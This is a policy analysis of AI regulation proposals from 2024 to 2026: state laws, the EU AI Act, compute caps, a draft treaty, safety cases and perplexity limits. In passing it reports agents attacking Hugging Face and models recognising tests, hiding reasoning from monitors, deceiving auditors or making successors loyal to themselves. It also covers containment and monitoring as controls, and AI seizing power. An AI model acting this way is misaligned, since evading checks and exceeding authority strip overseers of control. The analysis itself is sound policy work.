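In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it for much beyond training and testing. Before training a model, developers would also have needed the ability to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened experts whose report shaped SB 53, which an analysis for the California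 State Assembly calls "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The attorney general could ask a court for an order against a violation and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. "Deploying" included the developer's own use of a model but excluded training and testing, so the ban would not have prevented anyone from building such a model.

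The ban never took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill in December 2025 and an amendment she had negotiated in March 2026. The amended text, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the ban and the power to seek a court order, and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also narrows the duty to report accidents. The original duty covered cases in which a model acted without a user's request, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, and would have fit the Hugging Face attack much better than the amended one does.

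Under the amended act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, and Illinois has the same rule. The requirement resembles a licence, but officials don't assess the model before accepting the statement, which mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

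It is uncertain how much the lost bans would have achieved. The state would have had to show that a risk was unreasonable, which is difficult if testers can't tell whether a model is safe. A court might also have judged a developer by what careful competitors do. A company that used every known method would then probably have avoided liability, and the outcome rule would have worked much like a requirement to use those methods. A bolder court could have reasoned that releasing a model is unreasonable precisely when no known method controls it. The ban would then have capped capability, at least for released models.

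The EU has kept stronger powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. Losing the European market would be costly enough to influence what companies build, but a developer outside the EU could accept that loss and continue training.

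Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice, published on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closer to conditional development, because it lets a signatory proceed with developing or releasing a model only if the systemic risk is acceptable. A signatory that has used every known safeguard and documented its work still can't proceed if the risk remains unacceptable. The commitment is therefore an exception to the claim that existing rules concern only methods. Its weakness is that the company sets the criteria and makes the first judgement, much as it does under its own voluntary policy.

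### The case for requiring safety practices anyway

A mandate can be worth having even if it leaves most of the danger in place. New York's legislature found, in the amended RAISE Act, that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. A law obliges careless developers to do at least some of what careful ones do, and makes it harder for the careful ones to stop when competition increases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations around the world.

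Known methods can reduce many of the risks these laws cover. Good security makes it harder for criminals to steal a model, and filters make it harder for users to get help with a biological weapon. The failures behind the Hugging Face attack were also partly ordinary. If OpenAI had already promised in its framework the isolation and monitoring that it added afterwards, an auditor checking its internal controls might have found before the attack that they were missing.

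Mandates also build some of the institutions that a capability cap would need. To enforce a cap, officials would have to know who trains the largest models and what those models can do, and they would need inspectors with access to company records. New York's new office will publish a list of large developers and receive their assessments of internal risks. Developers will fund the office, which can add reporting requirements and, from 2028, will publish an annual report with any changes to the act that it recommends. The Illinois bill requires developers to hire auditors, which will in effect fund a profession of AI auditing, and it protects employees who warn officials about a catastrophic danger. A cap would still need a way to measure how much compute a company uses, which neither state's measures provide.

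Disclosure may help settle whether a cap is necessary. New York and Illinois will require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and will forbid materially misleading statements about that risk. A company that can't show that its model is under control may therefore have to say so or take a legal risk by claiming otherwise. But the acts excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely trusted weak tests would probably avoid a penalty.

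Political support is another advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. A ban on more capable models would be unlikely to get as much support. The companies' backing suggests that the bill requires little that they weren't already prepared to do, and a critic might suspect them of shaping the rules to suit themselves.

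People who want a cap therefore have good reasons to support these laws, unless the laws make a cap less likely. That could happen if legislators took clean audits as evidence that the models themselves were safe. Auditors could reduce this danger by reporting which risks the developer's methods can't yet measure, but none of the three state acts requires this.

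## Proposals for a compute cap and a ban on superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

Under the laws of 2024 to 2026, the number of operations in a training run determines which duties apply. Some researchers and campaigners want to cap that number. Their best-known public demand is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. As quoted by Scher and colleagues, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable.

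The statement sets conditions for ending a ban but doesn't explain how to enforce one. A month later, Scher and colleagues proposed a halt, along with a draft treaty intended to enforce it. Each of the treaty's 15 articles has notes on the reasoning behind it and on similar provisions in earlier treaties.

### A ceiling on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system cannot be safely tested for this ability, and nobody knows how close developers could come to it before it was too late. The draft therefore also forbids work that materially advances towards superintelligence, and it sets numerical limits on training, which it describes as best guesses.

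| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The threshold is also well below GPT-4, which the 2023 pause letter used as its limit. MIRI's *Summary* describes GPT-4 as the first of about 30 models to have passed 10^25 FLOP. People could keep using all of these models, but nobody could train another of that size. Scher and colleagues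 chose a low threshold because they don't know where the danger begins and want a margin for better algorithms.

In the monitored band, a developer would have to show its code and training data to a central technical body before starting a training run. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also grant exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars, even above the ban's threshold.

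The two countries would lead the coalition through an executive council, and others could join later. The council could act only if its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

### Finding and watching the chips

A ceiling on training is enforceable only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely.

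Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and the police.

New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

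Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, because the treaty allows people to run existing models. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing people to run models. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. If they still couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

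A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors, but the executive council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this weakness, the draft relies on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the other members would offer asylum.

The proposal also suits the models of 2025 better than those of late 2026. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence themselves. They warned that once such models existed, governments would need to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. OpenAI's claim about how much research its agents now do is its own estimate, but it suggests that the period when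 controlling training is enough may be ending. Scher and colleagues still called the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today" in the version of their paper published in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI.

### How better algorithms wear down a cap

Capability can keep rising under a fixed compute limit because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues, relying on the same study by Ho and colleagues as Carlsmith, estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the largest legal training run after three years would be as capable as a run with 27 times the compute at the start. If the rate were sixfold, the multiple would be 216.

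| Years since the cap began | What a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth at 3 times a year | What it is worth at 6 times a year | Where the cap must stand to hold ability constant at 3 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

At the sixfold rate, a legal training run in the third year would produce a model comparable to one that took more than 10^26 FLOP when the cap began.

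The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which is an improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. A sixfold rate is a little above that range, but their data end in 2023, before AI systems did much of the research. Progress also comes in jumps. They estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. One such advance could eliminate the margin of a cap set with two years to spare.

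The simplest remedy is a falling cap, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. To offset a threefold annual improvement, officials would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall from 10^24 to 10^22, the draft's threshold for monitoring, in a little over four years.

But the size limit for unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. Sixteen H100s need about two years of continuous work to reach 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider slow enough to leave clusters of that size unmonitored. If the required compute fell threefold each year, then after about two and a half years a single H100 could do the equivalent work in the same two years. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI, so an ordinary PC could do it one or two years later. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers,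 and they think it would be wrong to try.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes the cap less effective. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A run on more efficient chips takes the same number of operations but uses less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit. Governments would also have to ban funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited research. Research on a particular use, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

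To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to frontier models. The main precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had discovered it.

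The research ban would have to be very effective. Even if it cut the rate of improvement from 3 times a year to 1.2, the cap would slip by a factor of about 38 over 20 years, more than it would in three years without a research ban. A halt lasting decades would therefore probably need a falling cap as well. The draft allows for one by letting the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it.

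### Why the authors want a long halt

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they object to planning for one because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might run out before the research was done, whereas leaders could end a long halt early if the research went well. They also expect governments to need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse, and concentrated power, even if someone solved alignment quickly.

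Supporters of these proposals also don't want to wait for clearer signs of danger, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. They think leaving the decision to an international standards body wouldn't help, because it would lack the same knowledge developers lack.

Automated alignment research is the hardest case for Scher and colleagues. If AI systems could do decades of research in a few years, a short pause might be enough. They concede that automating the research might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they call it "an irresponsible gamble". An early system might not be clever enough to solve the problem quickly, and a cleverer one would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the system's research or find a way to get useful work from a system they didn't trust.

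In 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers mitigated ten chosen alignment failures, which slightly weakens the first of these doubts. This result does less to answer the second, because a deceptive automated researcher could also do well on failures that people already know how to check.

The treaty would have no end date. The authors suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions: an alignment field with years of success behind it, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that would then proceed with care. They leave the details open. Anyone who wanted the halt to continue could always question whether a consensus existed, and the similar condition in the October statement has the same difficulty. A record of success with weaker systems would still be indirect evidence about superintelligence.

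### Other ways to design a limit

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping both the compute used to train a model and the speed at which anyone may run one. The second cap addresses a weakness in the MIRI draft, which doesn't limit how much compute people may use to run an existing model. Using more compute to run a finished model can make it more capable, and an AI that runs fast enough can do months of human work in days.

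Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" in 2025 to prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. MIRI had used the similar term "Off Switch" in an earlier research agenda for the technical and legal means of stopping AI development. The agenda covered what features the switch would need and how governments could use controls on specialised chips to maintain a halt. MIRI's researchers already thought that a halt was the most credible way to avoid human extinction, but people who disagree could still want the switch, much as Carlsmith wants brakes.

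The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a very different design in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends this design, called "Plan A", through a story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Proposal | What it would limit | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Any development of superintelligence | Conditions for lifting a ban, but no means of enforcing it |
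| Aguirre's caps | Training compute and running speed | Covers the use of models as well as their creation |
| Compute Pause Button | Access to computing power | Acts on the supply of computing, before a model exists |
| MIRI's Off Switch | Nothing until governments decide to halt | Prepares the means to stop in advance |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training compute, large chip clusters and AI research | A long halt below the frontier of 2025 |
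| Plan A | Capability, under a ceiling that rises over time | Builds AI at the level of top human experts, then pauses |

Most of these are input caps. The October statement and Plan A limit capability itself, although Plan A would also use limits on compute.

### A ceiling that rises

Plan A begins much like the MIRI treaty. The United States and China count their chips, move nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect, and pause all new training. Once the two governments have negotiated joint rules, companies resume training, and the governments raise the permitted level of capability together. Thomas Larsen, who proposed a licensing system in the 2023 debate, now works on Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him saying that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

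In the story, companies stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the safety of this stage doesn't depend on having solved alignment. The systems would work inside guarded data centres with connections too slow to copy a model out in any reasonable time, and other AI systems would monitor them. Billions of the confined systems would then work on alignment. Alexander says these controls wouldn't contain a true superintelligence, so nobody would build one until alignment was solved.

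The plan calls a complete halt "Plan S" and expresses some sympathy for it. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the plan's warning that even a well-implemented halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then resume under worse conditions. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The American and Russian limits on nuclear arms lasted much longer but expired in 2026.

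Hidden chips are another reason not to wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second estimate depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith uses, a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips could match a training run on all of them after about four years. That is short enough to matter for a halt intended to last decades, although matching such a run would not necessarily produce superintelligence, and a secret project would have less compute for experiments.

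Under the MIRI treaty, lawful AI stops advancing, so a secret project could eventually overtake it unless algorithms also stop improving. Plan A keeps lawful projects ahead by letting them use nearly all the chips to advance. It also requires companies to publish their algorithms so that each country can see what the other is doing and ask for a ban if it objects, but a secret project could read these publications too. Plan A therefore depends on the hidden share of chips staying small and on nobody discovering how to build dangerous AI with very little compute. The MIRI treaty depends less on these conditions, but only if governments can hold back a whole field of research.

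The plans' proponents also differ in how much risk they accept. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopted Plan A. Scher and colleagues regard 10 per cent as unacceptable, so Plan A is too risky by their standard. Kokotajlo argues that every alternative is worse, including a halt that collapses. MIRI's plan is preferable if a treaty could last for 30 years, but if it is likely to fail within ten, there is good reason to use those years as Plan A does.

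Neither plan has much political support. According to the same summary, Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and Semafor compared the plan's picture of world leadership to a fairy tale. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist. They describe a gradual route to the treaty, starting with a joint declaration and a hotline between the two governments, followed by advance notice of large training runs, and only then by binding limits.

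### Compute as a measure of danger

Critics also object that compute is a poor proxy for ability. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop some harmless models and let through some dangerous ones, such as a small model built for biology.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. An inspector can estimate the number of operations in advance from the code and the chips, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Some models can also recognise tests, so a capability cap like Plan A's needs a measurement that developers don't yet know how to make reliably.

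Other parts of the treaty would reduce these errors. Exceptions for medical and other specialised AI would permit some harmless large models. The technical body would test models trained in the monitored band, and could lower the thresholds if small models proved more capable than expected. The approved list of techniques would catch some new methods that make a small training run unusually effective.

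These measures work better against general-purpose AI than against narrow tools. A dangerous biology model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP would escape monitoring. That is a serious weakness in a law against biological weapons, but it matters less in a treaty against superintelligence, which seems to need a great deal of computing with current methods. Scher and colleagues admit that a different way of building AI could remove this advantage, and that their treaty would then need changes and might be much harder to enforce.

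### Uranium, chips and surveillance

The MIRI treaty borrows many of its inspection methods from nuclear agreements, but AI chips are harder to control than uranium. The same chip can answer customers' questions, model the climate or train a banned system. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but a chip looks the same whatever it was used for. Banning chips would also deprive far more people of something they use than banning uranium would.

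Like AI chips, uranium has peaceful uses, and governments permit them under inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras, according to Scher and colleagues. They would permit chips under inspection too, and they expect access to AI infrastructure to encourage countries to join their proposed agreement. The nuclear example shows that inspectors can monitor a technology without abolishing it. But chips leave no equivalent of enriched uranium, so inspectors would have to monitor them continuously. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but it didn't prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building weapons, and a similar record with superintelligence could be fatal.

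Many critics of Plan A said that tracking chips would require a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the plan's rules with those that already apply to addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't made the United States a police state. AI chips have far fewer makers and buyers than medicines, and almost nobody has an H100 at home because it costs about $40,000. He guesses that the chip industry would go from about as regulated as the average American industry to among the most regulated 5 per cent.

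Alexander also argues that ordinary computers could stay outside the system for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, and no government could use that many in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or make manufacturers redesign the chips. He accepts that Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss of freedom.

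This is a good defence of registering chips and inspecting data centres, but a weaker one of the MIRI treaty, because the treaty would also have officials question researchers, track their jobs and punish them for publishing certain ideas, and no rule about Xanax does anything similar. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research and hope to keep the restrictions narrow. They also argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power.

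That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is fairly near. For everyone else, the powers to police research would be an immediate burden in return for speculative protection. The proposal could omit those powers and keep the controls on chips, but if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, officials would have to choose within about five years between monitoring home computers and letting the cap fail.

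## The dispute of autumn 2026 over what a limit should be tied to

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* used "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a stated level of capability. The employees had asked for the means to slow down but left open what should determine how fast developers may go.

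Amodei adopted the phrase in the first of his two essays on the subject, published on 12 September. He had been convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception from them. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed evaluators embedded in every frontier company, then common standards and limits on "unchecked" progress among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at global coordination.

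According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit such evaluators too, while Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Neither settled how a limit would work. Over the next eleven weeks, people proposed tying it to evidence that a model is safe, to its measured ability, or to the resources developers put into research.

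### Permission that depends on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Under a limit tied to safety cases, developers may increase capability as far as they can show is safe, and must stop when an auditor or regulator finds their argument unconvincing.

OpenAI now applies the idea to training as well as release. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September that the industry's older frameworks focused on finished models. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable.

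At the end of that month, OpenAI published guidelines on measures that such a case might draw on, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks. They should track whether it recognises tests, and set a level of awareness at which they block the run. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its reasoning from monitors. Developers should also attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and run a live monitor that can pause training automatically.

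Much of this concerns containment. A developer could argue that even if the model tried something harmful, the test environment would hold or the monitor would catch it in time. This is reasonable when the developer understands the model's abilities, but the argument gets weaker as the model gets better at finding flaws in software. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model by staff or customers.

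In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models. Embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and worked as described. A waiting period would limit the use of new models to build their successors. The fifth principle, quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

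The government could stop internal training as well as commercial releases. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they aren't secretive or arbitrary, according to passages quoted by Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm.

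Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. That is a much weaker test than the one in his proposed law. A company that doesn't know whether it can control its next model could carry on under the weaker test, because it hasn't concluded that control is impossible. The fifth principle should stop the same company, because it couldn't show a matching improvement in safety.

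### The objection that nobody can write a good safety case

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, the AI Futures Project's blog published Alek Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), which argues against this kind of limit. Westover was replying to the general idea rather than to Amodei. His main argument is that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to let progress continue. Westover expects the companies to go on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

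An example with invented numbers shows how little a weak audit might achieve. Suppose half of the models that reach a dangerous level are unsafe, auditors approve every safe one, and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones also pass because they recognise the tests. Of every 100 models, auditors approve 50 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones. About 44 per cent of the approved models are unsafe, compared with 50 per cent without an audit.

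If only 10 per cent of the unsafe models passed, the share of approved models that are unsafe would fall to about 9 per cent. But a company whose safety case fails has a strong incentive to fix what the auditors noticed and try again. If each attempt gives an unsafe model another 10 per cent chance of approval, then after three attempts 27 per cent of the unsafe models will have passed, and about 21 per cent of the approved models will be unsafe.

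Westover also thinks better audits wouldn't be enough. Even if a magic box could correctly determine whether deploying a model in a given way would cause direct harm, he would not rely on blocking dangerous deployments. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for it, from a company that came close to building one. He compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

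A promise to stop later is also hard for anyone else to believe, whereas a company that accepts a burdensome limit now shows that it is serious. If bad behaviour in a test can delay a model, the company has a reason to avoid tests in which the model might behave badly. The public would then know less about what frontier systems can do.

### What can be said for safety cases

Some of these objections apply less to Amodei's version than to the one Westover describes. Amodei would have companies assess a model before training starts, include security among the risks, and let the government stop internal work. A regulator could also set the limit some distance below the point where models become dangerous. But that requires a reliable margin, and Anthropic found in the first year of its own policy that it couldn't predict one with confidence.

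The AI Futures Project's own work also gives grounds to challenge the claim that no compelling safety case exists even in theory. Its Plan A would confine expert-level AI in guarded data centres, which is the outline of a safety case for a dangerously capable system. The case is hardly compelling, since Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15 per cent. But it suggests that safety cases vary in strength, and that a regulator might learn something useful from one that falls short of proof.

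If Westover is right about the state of knowledge, a strict auditor would refuse every dangerously capable model, so his objection is a prediction that auditors won't be strict. The release of Astra gives that prediction some support, but OpenAI itself made the decision to release it. A law that gave such decisions to someone with no stake in the product would at least make a strict decision more likely.

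The AI Futures Project itself gave the best defence of this approach in its August proposals. It wrote that a well-implemented limit on risk would be ideal, because people care about risk and the pace of development is only a rough stand-in for it. Under such a limit, several outside bodies with employee-level access would each estimate the risk from a company's work over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company to exceed a set figure.

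In the group's example, which used made-up assessments, full-speed development carried a 75 per cent chance that AI would permanently take power, and regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent without giving up the American lead. Three frontier companies could then each be allowed roughly a 1 per cent risk a month, since a combined 3 per cent a month adds up to 40 per cent in about 17 months. US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but the group thought even 1 per cent a month might be extremely difficult for AI companies to achieve.

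A limit on risk gives companies incentives that a simple slowdown doesn't. They might agree to use safer algorithms that need ten times as much computing, since this would lower the risk assigned to each of them. If staff caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company would need to withdraw the model and find a remedy, which matters more than slowing down. Developers could also move quickly while the danger was low and save their caution for later. A fixed percentage cap on research compute does nearly the opposite, because it gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak.

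The same August document anticipates much of Westover's criticism, warning that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe and that a poor version of the scheme could crowd out limits that are harder to game. The group put risk thresholds last in its proposed sequence because they need the most preparation. Westover's title ends with "right now", and he too wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment. Both mainly disagree with Amodei over whether government should rely on such assessments before that science exists.

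### What perplexity measures

The limit could instead be tied to how capable a model is. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains previously private figures for the company's own models.

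A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it hasn't been trained on. If the model gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives each correct next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average inside the brackets, and measures it mainly on its internal computer code. The third column below converts OpenAI's figures to perplexity on the usual assumption that they are natural logarithms.

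| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Models of 2026 | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
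| Expected next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going past it. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thinks there is little time, because AI systems might produce an "avalanche" of fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to speed up alignment research too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

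A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a fixed cap on training compute, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms improve a model's predictions, its perplexity falls, so the limit doesn't have to change. A developer can also track perplexity during pretraining and stop at the agreed level, without waiting to test the finished model.

### What perplexity misses

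Perplexity captures little of the gains that come after pretraining. A model that reasons step by step can be far more capable than one that answers at once, although the two may predict ordinary text equally well. Pachocki admits this, and OpenAI's graph shows how much it matters. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone and set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

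Companies would also have trouble comparing their scores, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/8. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 8. The other splits it in two, giving the first half a probability of 1/2 and the second half 1/4. Its perplexity is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring per letter rather than per token would remove this difference, but companies also train on different mixtures of text, which can make a model look better or worse on a given test set. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, the head of Microsoft's AI division said that companies' scores were not directly comparable.

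Equal steps on the scale may also represent very unequal steps in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, because most sentences could have continued in several ways, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.60, moving from 0.99 to 0.91 would close about a fifth of the remaining distance, but moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of it. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the minimum to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals could therefore allow much larger leaps later, when they would be most dangerous.

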